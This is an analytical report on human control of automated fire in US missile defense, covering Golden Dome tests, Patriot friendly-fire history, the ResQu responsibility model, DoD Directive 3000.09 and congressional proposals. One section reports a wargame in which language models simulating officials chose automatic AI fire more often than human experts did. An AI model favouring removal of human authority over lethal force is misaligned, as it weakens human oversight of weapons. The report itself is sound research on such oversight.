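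The exercise, called FTX-40, tested the first half of an engagement, in which the ship had to find a fast, turning object, track it and work out a firing solution. The Missile Defense Agency also reports that data from space passed through fire control to the ship for the simulated shot. This is relevant to the dispute over whether satellites can track a glider well enough to fire on it, but the announcement gives no figures for how accurate or prompt the data were. Whether a simulated interceptor hits its target depends on the speed and agility its programmers assumed, and Wright and Tracy doubt the SM-6 on both counts.

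An actual interception had taken place a year earlier, on March 28, 2024, when a destroyer used an SM-6 to hit a medium-range ballistic missile in its terminal phase in a test called FTM-32, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *MDA, Navy Conducts Successful Intercept with SM-6; Advances collaboration with Australia* (2024). Missiles of that range exceed Mach 5, so the target was hypersonic in speed, but the Missile Defense Agency describes only the 2025 target as maneuvering. The agency planned to fire a live SM-6 at the type of target used in 2025 in a later test, FTM-43.

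Even that test would say little about reliability. If n independent tests all succeed, the lowest success rate that fits the result at 95 percent confidence is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

A single successful interception mainly shows that interception is possible. At 95 percent confidence, one success in one test shows only that the interceptor works at least 5 percent of the time, and five successes in a row show a rate of at least 55 percent. It takes 29 straight successes to show a rate of at least 90 percent. Engineers also learn from ground tests and simulations, so they know more about an interceptor's reliability than these figures imply.

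### The Golden Dome tests of 2026

By August 2026 Golden Dome's managers had held two large tests, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In January General Guetlein had asked for a summer test, and several agencies put it together in less than six months, according to Aerospace America (2026). His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests were meant to validate software and links between sensors and shooters that may differ from today's. DefenseScoop reports that they were also meant to strain the system over greater distances than before. The program office plans larger tests over the following year if Congress provides the money.

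Guetlein concluded that the command system, sensors and weapons "are going to be effective against the threats as they are currently designed." He did not say what equipment the military had tested, and he called the White Sands event "a fraction" of what the program must do by 2028. The 2026 events are better understood as trials of Golden Dome's parts, because Pentagon officials had earlier scheduled its first major test for the last quarter of 2028, according to Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*.

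Automation featured most openly in a laser demonstration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "first milestone test" for Golden Dome and said that a system named Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had worked "flawlessly and autonomously," The Debrief reports. This was probably the June event at White Sands described in Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth*, where he watched lasers of 20 to 300 kilowatts and several microwave weapons fire. Neither account explains who approved the shots. "Autonomously" could mean that the system picked its targets and fired on its own, or that an operator approved each target first. The distinction matters even for short-range weapons like these. In February, the 20-kilowatt laser scored the American military's first acknowledged laser kill against what Laser Wars notes was a friendly target at the Mexican border.

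The Army designed its annual exercise, the Integrated Fires Test Campaign, to test Guam's missile defenses. Republic World reported in March 2025 that the Army was reworking the 2026 exercise to focus on artificial intelligence and autonomy for Golden Dome. Under the reported plan, a person would still give the final authorization, but soldiers would visit some launch sites only every few weeks.

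### Testing the authority to fire

None of these accounts describes a test of engagement authority, which would vary who gives the order to fire and hold everything else constant. The same tracks could go to a crew that must approve each shot, to a crew that can only veto, and to software alone. Some of the tracks would have to be friendly or civilian, with faults that occur in real operations, such as a broken transponder or a late radio call. The testers would then count both the missiles that got through and the mistaken shots. Automatic fire will always appear perfectly safe in a test with one hostile target and nothing else in the sky, because no mistaken shot is possible.

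Measuring rare mistakes also takes many trials. Patriot crews in 2003 mistakenly engaged about one friendly sortie in 20,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new arrangement does better, testers would need about 60,000 friendly tracks without a mistake, since the number of error-free trials required is roughly three divided by the error rate. No test range could fly that many aircraft, but software can easily process that many recorded tracks, and people could judge them too. At ten seconds each, 60,000 tracks would take 167 hours, or about one working day for each of 20 officers. The officers would know that nothing was at stake and would soon be bored, although operators also get bored on real duty.

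### Patriot crews and battle managers

The best-known research on missile defense operators is John Hawley's. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army asked him and his colleagues to find out how crews had contributed. They traced the problem to the system's design and the crews' training. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the crew with the remaining tasks, without asking whether those tasks made a workable job. The Army had then trained crews in set drills, which prepared them poorly for when the computer was wrong.

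Hawley's evidence comes from accident findings and decades of work with crews. It describes many causes but includes no comparison group, so it cannot be used to estimate how many mistakes better training would prevent, or whether a well-trained crew would perform better in semi-automatic mode than in automatic. His account fits the British inquiry's criticism of crew training in the Tornado case.

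The US Air Force has compared people and software directly in a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second trial, in 2025, battle managers matched weapons to targets with and without the help of software from several teams. The Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, was about as accurate as people working alone, and offered 30 times as many options. In a later trial, people took an average of 19 minutes to produce their plans, and reviewers considered 48 percent of these workable, compared with 97 percent of the plans from the best software.

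The last comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several programs against people in general. More importantly, these were planning problems, in which a battle manager has 19 minutes to arrange a set of attacks, unlike a ship's officer who has ten seconds to decide whether one track is hostile. The results support automating how weapons are assigned but are little help in deciding who should authorize a defensive shot.

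### How much does the person contribute?

An officer who approves every shot may still have almost no influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure that influence. They use an automated weapon as their example. A machine labels each object as a target or not, and a person who sees the label decides whether to fire. The person's share of the outcome is

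share = H(X|Y)/H(X)

where X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's label. H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable the officer's decision remains once the label is known. The share is zero if the officer always follows the label, because no unpredictability remains, and one if the officer ignores it.

The right choice for the officer depends on how well each party can tell targets from harmless objects. Douer and Meyer express this as sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average harmless object in whatever the observer measures. The example below uses their settings, in which one object in five is a target and the penalty for missing a target is one and a half times the penalty for firing on something harmless.

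Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and that the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and the officer a sensitivity of 1. The machine labels 193 tracks hostile, 54 of them wrongly. An officer who makes the best use of the label and their own observation fires on 178 of those 193 tracks, and on 7 of the 807 that the machine labeled harmless.

1. The officer fires on 185 tracks in 1,000, so p is 0.185 and H(X) is 0.691 bits.
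2. Among the tracks labeled hostile, the unpredictability of the decision is 0.401 bits. Among those labeled harmless it is 0.071 bits.
3. Weighting these by the number of tracks gives H(X|Y) = 0.193 × 0.401 + 0.807 × 0.071, or 0.135 bits.
4. The officer's share is 0.135/0.691, or just under 20 percent.

This agrees with Douer and Meyer, who find that the share drops below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person. Above three times, it is close to zero. The same calculation for other officers gives these results:

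| Who decides | Officer's share | Hostile tracks fired on, of 200 | Harmless tracks fired on, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0% | 139 | 54 |
| Officer with sensitivity 0.8 | 10% | 137 | 50 |
| Officer with sensitivity 1 | 20% | 138 | 47 |
| Officer with sensitivity 2 | 55% | 162 | 35 |

Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile." The table supports a milder conclusion. The officer with a 20 percent share overrules few labels, but about 11 of the refusals spare something harmless, and total mistaken shots fall from 54 to 47. The formula measures how often the officer's decision departs from what the label predicts, regardless of whether the departure saves an airliner. An officer who correctly overruled the machine once in 10,000 tracks would therefore score almost nothing.

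The model probably overstates how useful officers are in a combat information center. It assumes that the person and the machine observe unrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its radar echo. An officer at a console usually sees radar data that the computer has already processed, and so can add much less. The infrared camera on newer Phalanx mounts gives the operator separate evidence, which is one reason human approval is worth more there against slow targets. Douer and Meyer also assume a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how good the machine is.

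The model does not include time, which Douer and Meyer leave to future work. Time pressure can still affect the result indirectly if haste makes people worse at telling targets apart. If a short deadline cuts the officer's sensitivity from 1 to 0.8, the share falls from 20 to 10 percent. Measuring how much ten seconds of pressure reduces an officer's sensitivity would require experiments on crews.

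The model leaves out time, so it can also give the same share to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, since both see the same label and can overrule it. That holds only while the person has time to act, so the two arrangements differ most when deadlines are shortest.

The person's share also depended on preferences about the possible mistakes. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the person and was set to weigh those mistakes as the person did, the person's share was under 10 percent. It rose to between 40 and 50 percent when their thresholds for firing differed more than tenfold. An officer who dreads shooting down a friendly jet far more than the programmers did will often overrule a better classifier. That may be sound judgment if the programmers undervalued the jet, but it will let more missiles through.

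*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on volunteers who did a classification task in the laboratory with help from systems of different quality. The share of responsibility they took, and the share they felt they had, both closely matched the model's predictions. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better than they were. Investigators found the opposite problem, excessive trust, among Patriot crews. The volunteers had not spent months in training that told them to trust the system, and they were not under threat of missile attack. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), another early application, covers only a simple form of automation with one type of failure, so the model still needs to be tested on something like an air defense crew.

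### A wargame about automatic fire

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, asked 214 national security experts to choose between automatic and manual fire. The experts, in 48 teams, played senior American officials in a fictional crisis with China in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese maritime militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and the group's commander asks for permission to switch on a new AI-enabled defense system that links all the ships' weapons. According to the briefing, full autonomy makes the system 25 to 30 percent more effective because it can engage faster.

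The teams recommended rules to the President and could select several options. These included automatic fire, in which the AI chooses the target and fires, having the AI choose the target and a person fire, having a person do both, restricting fire, and forbidding it entirely. In the second half of the game, the President had approved the system regardless of the teams' advice, and a destroyer that was part of it opened fire on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The teams then planned a response.

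Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time and told others 95 to 99 percent. They also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither had a significant effect on what the human teams chose. The accuracy result is surprising, because the difference is large enough to matter to a careful official. Out of 300 contacts, the more accurate version would get 3 to 15 wrong and the less accurate one 45 to 90.

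However, the finding is weaker than it sounds, because with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of around 40 percentage points or more. Accuracy may well affect officials' choices by less than that. The paper also compares the choices of people and models without stating what share of the human teams chose automatic fire, so planners cannot use it to judge how willing experts are to delegate.

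The researchers then had three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate whole teams of players in the same game. The models and the experts made similar choices on about half of the 21 possible actions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI system, but only to choose targets, with a person firing. GPT-3.5 let the system fire by itself in about 18 more games per hundred than GPT-4o did. When the researchers added the President's priorities to the briefing, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation last, GPT-3.5 chose automatic fire in about 14 more games per hundred.

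The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other. Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their decisions. A government would learn very little from such simulations about how its own officials would behave.

All three models are badly out of date, so these results should not be read as describing current ones. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold more convincing discussions, but doubted that further training would remove the unpredictable preferences. Three models from one company gave different advice on automatic fire, and a few lines of briefing changed it, so any newer model needs its own test with the wording that officers would use. The experiment also has little to do with the software in today's fire-control systems, which applies conditions that people wrote rather than holding a discussion.

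The game's scenario also matches missile defense poorly. The targets are small boats, it is hard to tell fishermen from militia, and the players have time to debate. A supersonic missile that crosses the horizon is far easier to identify and leaves no time for debate. The game is therefore better evidence about how officials set rules beforehand than about how crews would apply them.

### Planned targets and actual attacks

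Tests and experiments usually contain far more hostile tracks than a real watch does, which makes a machine's hostile labels appear more reliable than they would be on watch. With one track in five hostile, as in the example above, 139 of the machine's 193 hostile labels are correct, or 72 percent. If only one track in a hundred is hostile and the machine's settings stay the same, it correctly labels 7 hostile tracks but also labels 67 harmless ones as hostile, so only 9 percent of its hostile labels are correct. A crew that learned to trust the machine when one track in five was hostile would be wrong to trust it when only one in a hundred is. Hostile tracks were even rarer over Iraq in 2003.

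The crew's state of mind is also different on a test range, where sailors have rehearsed and know roughly when and from where the target will come. The tired team at Tower 22 failed to recognize a drone, and the crew of the *Vincennes*, expecting an attack, mistook an airliner for a fighter. A range test that alerts the crew and then sends a target cannot reveal either failure, because the crew is already watching for a threat and the approaching object really is a target.

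By contrast, the small scale of tests makes them too easy on the equipment. But in April 2024, American defenses coped with an Iranian attack several times larger than any the Missile Defense Agency had designed them for. This suggests that success in small tests can carry over to larger attacks, at least against ballistic missiles when defenders have several minutes of warning. A salvo of supersonic sea-skimming missiles is harder to defend against, and no published test comes close to reproducing one.

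Simulators could narrow the gap at modest cost. A crew can stand ordinary watches in a simulator for days, with realistic traffic and without being told whether an attack is coming. Testers could then switch the same crew between approval, veto and automatic fire, and measure how many seconds a human decision takes and how many mistakes it prevents.

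## The rules on automated engagement

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon may choose its own targets if senior officials have reviewed it, and supervised weapons that protect a crewed ship or base from missiles are exempt from that review. Phalanx easily fits this exemption, but an orbital interceptor that defends a whole continent probably does not.

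The Department of Defense's policy is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the 2023 text replaced it. A directive is an internal order, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval.

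### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select targets and fire on them "without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon designed so that people can step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups," that an operator has selected. Its computer may still find, track, identify and rank targets, and choose when to fire.

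The Just Security analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop and supervised ones with having a human on the loop. The midcourse interceptors in Alaska and California are semi-autonomous in normal use, because the release authority approves engaging each threat, even though the computer decides when to launch. Patriot has both semi-autonomous and supervised modes, and the directive treats any weapon with both as autonomous, even if its crew normally approves every shot.

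A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of target. An officer who approves a list of 20 tracks has therefore selected a group, and the weapon that fires on them is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead tells the computer to fire on any supersonic track that appears in the next ten minutes, the weapon is autonomous.

Just Security points out that the definition leaves some cases open. In its example, a commander sends drones against a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether they may hunt for the individual tanks. Missile defense has a similar problem. If an officer approves fire on one missile, and it then releases several warheads and a cloud of decoys, the computer has to choose among objects that had not yet separated when the officer decided.

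### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires all these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but it does not define "appropriate." According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. A short-range gun on a warship may need less supervision than an interceptor that can reach an airliner 100 km away.

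People can exercise this judgment before the engagement, when they design the weapon, write its doctrine statements or switch it on. The directive does not require anyone to look at a particular target before the weapon fires. It also does not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to a statement at the release of the 2023 version reported by Breaking Defense.

A Pentagon official has since described the policy differently. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, the official says that Pentagon policy keeps a human "always in the loop" for critical decisions, and attributes a similar principle to Directive 3000.09. If "in the loop" means approving each engagement, that is wrong, because the directive defines and permits weapons that need no such approval. The official may have meant only that a person activates the weapon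 and is responsible for its use. Phalanx in automatic mode would meet that looser standard, even though nobody approves each burst.

The directive's engineering requirements are more specific. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must also go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

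These requirements set no maximum error rate. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The officials who approve a weapon must decide whether a record like Patriot's in 2003, about one mistaken engagement for every 20,000 friendly sorties, would be acceptable.

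### The senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and has passed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want test evidence, trained operators, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does not work as intended. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

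The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review process in cases of urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a waiver policy for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions of the 2026 defense act. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it has applied the process to specific weapons, so the reviews are hard to judge from outside.

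### The exemption for missile defense

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including a group that covers much of missile defense. These are supervised autonomous weapons that engage "materiel targets" in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." They must protect either "installations with personnel" or "platforms with onboard personnel," such as ships. Either type of attack qualifies, and "time-critical" and "saturation" correspond to the two pressures that drive automation, speed and numbers.

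The table applies each condition to two fielded systems and to a space-based interceptor that fires automatically.

| Condition | Phalanx on a ship | Patriot guarding an air base | Interceptor in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator can stop it | Yes, but rarely before the first burst | Yes, even after launch | Only if officers can call off an interceptor in flight |
| Materiel targets | Missiles qualify | Missiles qualify; crewed aircraft are unclear | Missiles qualify |
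| Time-critical or saturation attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local defense | Within about 1.5 km | Within a few tens of kilometers | Thousands of kilometers from the defended territory |
| Installation or platform with people | The ship | The base | A continent, including its cities |

Phalanx's case is weakest on supervision, because the crew can seldom react in time to prevent a first mistaken burst. Under the directive's test, the weapon's design must let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx probably passes, because the crew can shut it off and it can harm little beyond the ship's immediate surroundings.

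Patriot passes the supervision test more clearly, since an operator can abort an interceptor in flight. Other conditions depend on how the Army uses the battery. A ballistic missile is plainly "materiel," which means equipment, but the directive does not settle whether a bomber with a crew qualifies. A battery protecting an air base is defending an installation with personnel, but a city is not an installation in ordinary military usage, and a battery that moves with advancing troops is not providing a "static" defense.

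Aegis falls somewhere in between. A destroyer that shoots down a missile aimed at itself meets every condition, and one that defends a nearby carrier meets the provision for "networked" defense of crewed platforms. But Aegis interceptors reach 150 km or more, and the directive sets no distance at which defense stops being local.

The exemption removes only the senior review. Testing, legal review and the requirement for human judgment still apply. Before development and again before fielding, the program must document why its weapon qualifies. Commanders need approval from the senior officials to use the weapon outside the exempt conditions.

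These conditions describe what a weapon is for but do little to prevent mistakes about what it is shooting at. The Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's two airmen in 2003 believed it was defending itself against an incoming missile, the kind of use the exemption covers. Protection against such errors has to come from the testing and training requirements or from narrower settings in the software.

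### Would an interceptor in orbit qualify?

Golden Dome's space-based interceptors could avoid the senior review in two ways. The simpler is to have an officer select every missile before an interceptor fires, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous, provided that it has no automatic mode at all. This is the more expensive option in the boost phase, because 30 seconds of decision time more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against a solid-fuel missile. Approving targets in advance would not help, because "any missile launched from this region tonight" describes a class of target rather than a specific group.

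The other way is to read the missile defense exemption broadly. It covers networked defense of an installation even when the weapon "is not co-located with the installation," and it sets no maximum distance. A lawyer for the program could argue that American military bases are installations with personnel, that a missile attack on them is time-critical, and that an interceptor in orbit is part of the network that defends them.

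The narrower reading is more convincing. An interceptor that hits a North Korean missile shortly after launch is roughly 11,000 km from Boston, and if that counts as local defense, the word "local" excludes almost nothing. The provision for weapons located elsewhere more plausibly covers a launcher or radar some distance from the base it protects. The program is also meant to protect much more than installations, since the 2025 order calls for defending the whole country.

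Timing is another problem for the broad reading. An automatic system could first fire about 45 seconds after launch, when nobody can yet identify the installation under attack. A Patriot battery at an air base does not have this problem because it engages missiles that are coming down nearby.

Even on the broad reading, the interceptor would need real supervision, which officers could provide after launch. If the system fires at 45 seconds and identification takes another 30, an interceptor with 120 seconds of flight would leave up to 90 seconds for an officer to call it off. Its designers would have to make it able to receive and obey that order, and the canceled shot would still use up an interceptor. But a human could stay on the loop without the larger constellation that approval before launch would require. Against the fastest-burning missiles, whose engines may stop after 100 seconds,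 an officer would have at most 25 seconds.

A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed "vehicles and/or vessels." It might apply to an interceptor that protects its own constellation, if a satellite counts as a vehicle, but not to one that protects a city.

The better reading, then, is that an automatic boost-phase interceptor needs both senior reviews. The program could still proceed, since the three officials could approve it or the deputy secretary could waive the requirement. The requirement would affect who must approve the interceptor and what evidence about mistaken shots they see before deciding. Without the reviews, that decision would be left to the ordinary acquisition process.

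The first review may also come late. Formal development generally begins only after a preliminary design review, so contractors in the Space Force's prize competition might fly their 2027 demonstrations before any of the three officials has formally reviewed the automatic mode.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense until September 3 to update the directive and requires a review every year. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest one public. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

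The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," which could mean fewer or faster reviews. It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." Supervision would satisfy that definition. The memorandum does not mention missile defense or require a person to approve each use of force.

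A small change in the exemption's wording could determine whether Golden Dome's automatic interceptors in orbit need the senior review. Deleting "local" from the exemption, or adding "national territory" to the list of things defended, would free them from the review. A clear statement that the exemption does not extend to space would subject them to it.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new text would prevent such incidents. He also asked whether enemies might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one, to turn an allied host country against American bases. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried because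 he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

Neither man was talking specifically about missile defense, where the two concerns are harder to separate. Patriot's history supports Gallego's fear of friendly fire. It only partly supports Horowitz's confidence, because the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode but later relaxed that rule.

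### What Congress proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense act on June 10, five days after the president's memorandum. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a framework that would write the existing senior review into law and add technical requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene in or end its operation, and fall back on manual control. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets.

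These requirements would allow automatic missile defense. Phalanx and Patriot already have supervisors and a means of stopping the weapon, and an interceptor in orbit could meet the same standard if officers could stop it. NOTUS notes that the bill demands "appropriate levels of human judgment" without detailing what that judgment would involve. The draft is more precise than the directive about the controls a weapon must have, but just as vague about when a person must use them.

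Its provisions on record-keeping might do more to improve missile defense. The committee wanted a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It could help establish how often automatic modes make mistakes, and a record of each target selection could show which shots a person had approved. Much of this would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, which would oversee the required tests. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

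The House version deferred more to the Pentagon, telling it to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. It also covered software that the directive barely addresses. As quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it called for guidelines on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including systems that recommend engagements. That would cover a program that labels a track hostile and leaves an officer five seconds to agree. The directive treats a weapon that uses such a program as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review, however little the officer contributes.

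Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. By mid-October, when they made the comparison, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still the committee's draft. The combined text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Its titles on procurement and research include narrower measures, such as standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, but no general framework like the Senate committee's. That is weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the framework, because the bill has nine divisions and the framework could be elsewhere in it.

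The difference between a law and a directive matters most for the senior review. The Pentagon will need Congress's consent to abolish the review if it becomes law. If it remains only in the directive, the revision that Trump ordered can narrow or remove it, or widen the exemption.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Its members called a first meeting of experts in 2013, and a standing group has worked on the subject since 2016. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments had not agreed on a ban by mid-2026, and Just Security attributes this largely to disputes over what the term means.

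Missile defense shows why the definition of an autonomous weapon is contentious. A treaty that banned everything within the Pentagon's definition would outlaw automatic mode on Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which navies and armies have relied on for decades. A ban on only unsupervised weapons would allow all three, but it would also allow an automatic interceptor in orbit, as long as an officer had some means of calling it off. A treaty could allow Phalanx and ban the orbital interceptor by limiting the area that a weapon may defend by itself, as the word "local" does in the American exemption, but governments would then have to agree on a distance.

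## What planners propose to delegate

The officials building Golden Dome have described only in general terms who or what will give the order to fire. They expect people to approve shots in peacetime and software to do more as the threat grows. A former Pentagon official has called for removing people altogether, while one contractor proposes a very small supervisory crew. Most of these statements are a few sentences from a speech or interview, so they are weaker evidence than a manual or a set of rules.

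Each proposal fits somewhere on a scale of five positions:

1. **Machine recommends:** software offers options, and a person chooses one and orders the shot.
2. **Person approves each shot:** the computer prepares an engagement and waits for approval.
3. **Person approves a group:** one order covers a fixed list of targets.
4. **Person can veto:** the system fires unless a supervisor stops it.
5. **No person:** the system fires under rules that people wrote beforehand, and nobody can stop the shot in time.

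### General Guetlein's sliding scale

General Guetlein, Golden Dome's director, told an Air and Space Forces Association conference on September 14, 2026, that the program's command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift toward "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant.

At the peacetime end of this range, a person fairly clearly approves each shot, or at least each group of shots. The other end is less clear, since "more automation" could mean faster recommendations, a human veto, or no person at all. A threat might also accelerate over years, as China and Russia build more missiles, over the days of a crisis, or within a single attack. Guetlein's contrast with peacetime suggests that he meant a crisis or an attack.

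A defense that normally waits for human approval is weakest against a surprise attack. By the American Physical Society's figures, a constellation that could cover ten solid-fuel missiles automatically could cover only four if officers took 30 seconds to decide. The opening salvo of a surprise attack would face that reduced coverage unless a commander had switched the defense to automatic on early warning or the software made the switch itself. This is a problem for Guetlein, whose stated priorities include stopping a decapitation strike. The problem is much smaller for midcourse defenses, because their officers have minutes to decide.

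Guetlein's earlier statements were more about the network than about the order to fire. In July 2025 he made command and control his first task and planned a demonstration every six months (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*). That December he said at a forum that companies were already working on the fire-control software (transcript in Reagan Foundation, *Defending the Homeland*, 2025). He later told a Senate subcommittee about the coalition of companies building the command system, but did not discuss who would authorize a shot (Guetlein, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

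He did promise the senators that Golden Dome would "expand decision space." Senator Deb Fischer had made a similar point at the December forum, that a working missile defense gives the President time to decide how to respond to an attack. The officer who approves an interceptor launch gets no extra time. If anything, the program would give the President that time by making interception faster and more automatic.

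Guetlein has left out some details to keep them secret. *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as saying in January 2026 that he had kept quiet to protect the system from adversaries. It is reasonable to hide exact firing criteria. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff have long published who may hold engagement authority in a theater of war, so the program could probably do the same without revealing much.

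### Smaller crews

Some officials want automation to reduce staffing and costs as well as save time. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said in February 2026 that more autonomy would reduce the number of people needed and therefore the cost of running the system. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* also quotes her as saying that AI would "rapidly present options to decision-makers," which puts it at the level of the scale where a machine makes recommendations.

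Major General Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programs, made a similar argument in 2025. GovConWire's *Could AI Boost Golden Dome's Autonomy?* (2025) reports that he wanted AI-enabled fire control and "more autonomously operated systems." A launcher usually has a crew of two or three soldiers. Lozano envisioned missiles in containers that soldiers could test remotely and would rarely visit, though according to Republic World, a person would still give the final authorization.

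Launcher crews do not normally decide what to shoot at, so removing them would not change who has the authority to engage. But it could remove a safeguard like the one at the midcourse system's sites, where soldiers can disconnect the interceptors by hand. An unattended launcher would need a reliable way to do this remotely.

The Pentagon showed companies an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" at an industry day in Huntsville, Alabama, in August 2025. Defense One obtained the slides for *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), and several attendees confirmed that they were authentic. Officials did not explain what the concept would mean in practice. One attendee's reasons for it were that an attack by Russia or China could involve hundreds of missiles instead of a handful, and that software can sort through them much faster than people can. Both reasons support automating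 tracking and weapon assignment, after which a person could still give approval.

Dan Wald, director of artificial intelligence at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, was more specific at a separate event in Huntsville that week. He proposed moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control, which would cut the crew from a dozen to "two men in a can." But he also said the software would give recommendations. Since a recommendation takes effect only if someone accepts it, it is somewhat unclear whether the two operators would approve shots or only veto them.

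Crew size could settle that question. At ten seconds per track, twelve people can judge 72 tracks in a minute, while two can judge only 12. The actual drop in capacity would be smaller, because some of the current twelve probably do other work. But if 100 missiles arrived in that minute, two operators could not approve each shot. They would have to approve whole groups or watch the system fire. A staffing plan adopted to save money could therefore change the operators' role from approving shots to vetoing them, without anyone openly deciding to make that change.

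Kathy Warden, head of the contractor Northrop Grumman, was more cautious at the December forum. She said AI in fire control needs governance and that the industry should look at it differently from AI that flies an uncrewed aircraft. She did not say whether a person should approve each shot. Her company has a commercial interest both in selling interceptors and in appearing responsible.

### Emil Michael's plan to match autonomy to risk

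Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, proposes varying the human role according to the risk of a mistake. He works outside the Golden Dome office, but under Directive 3000.09 the holder of his post helps decide whether a new autonomous weapon may enter formal development. In the All-In podcast interview *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he said the military was developing procedures for each scenario.

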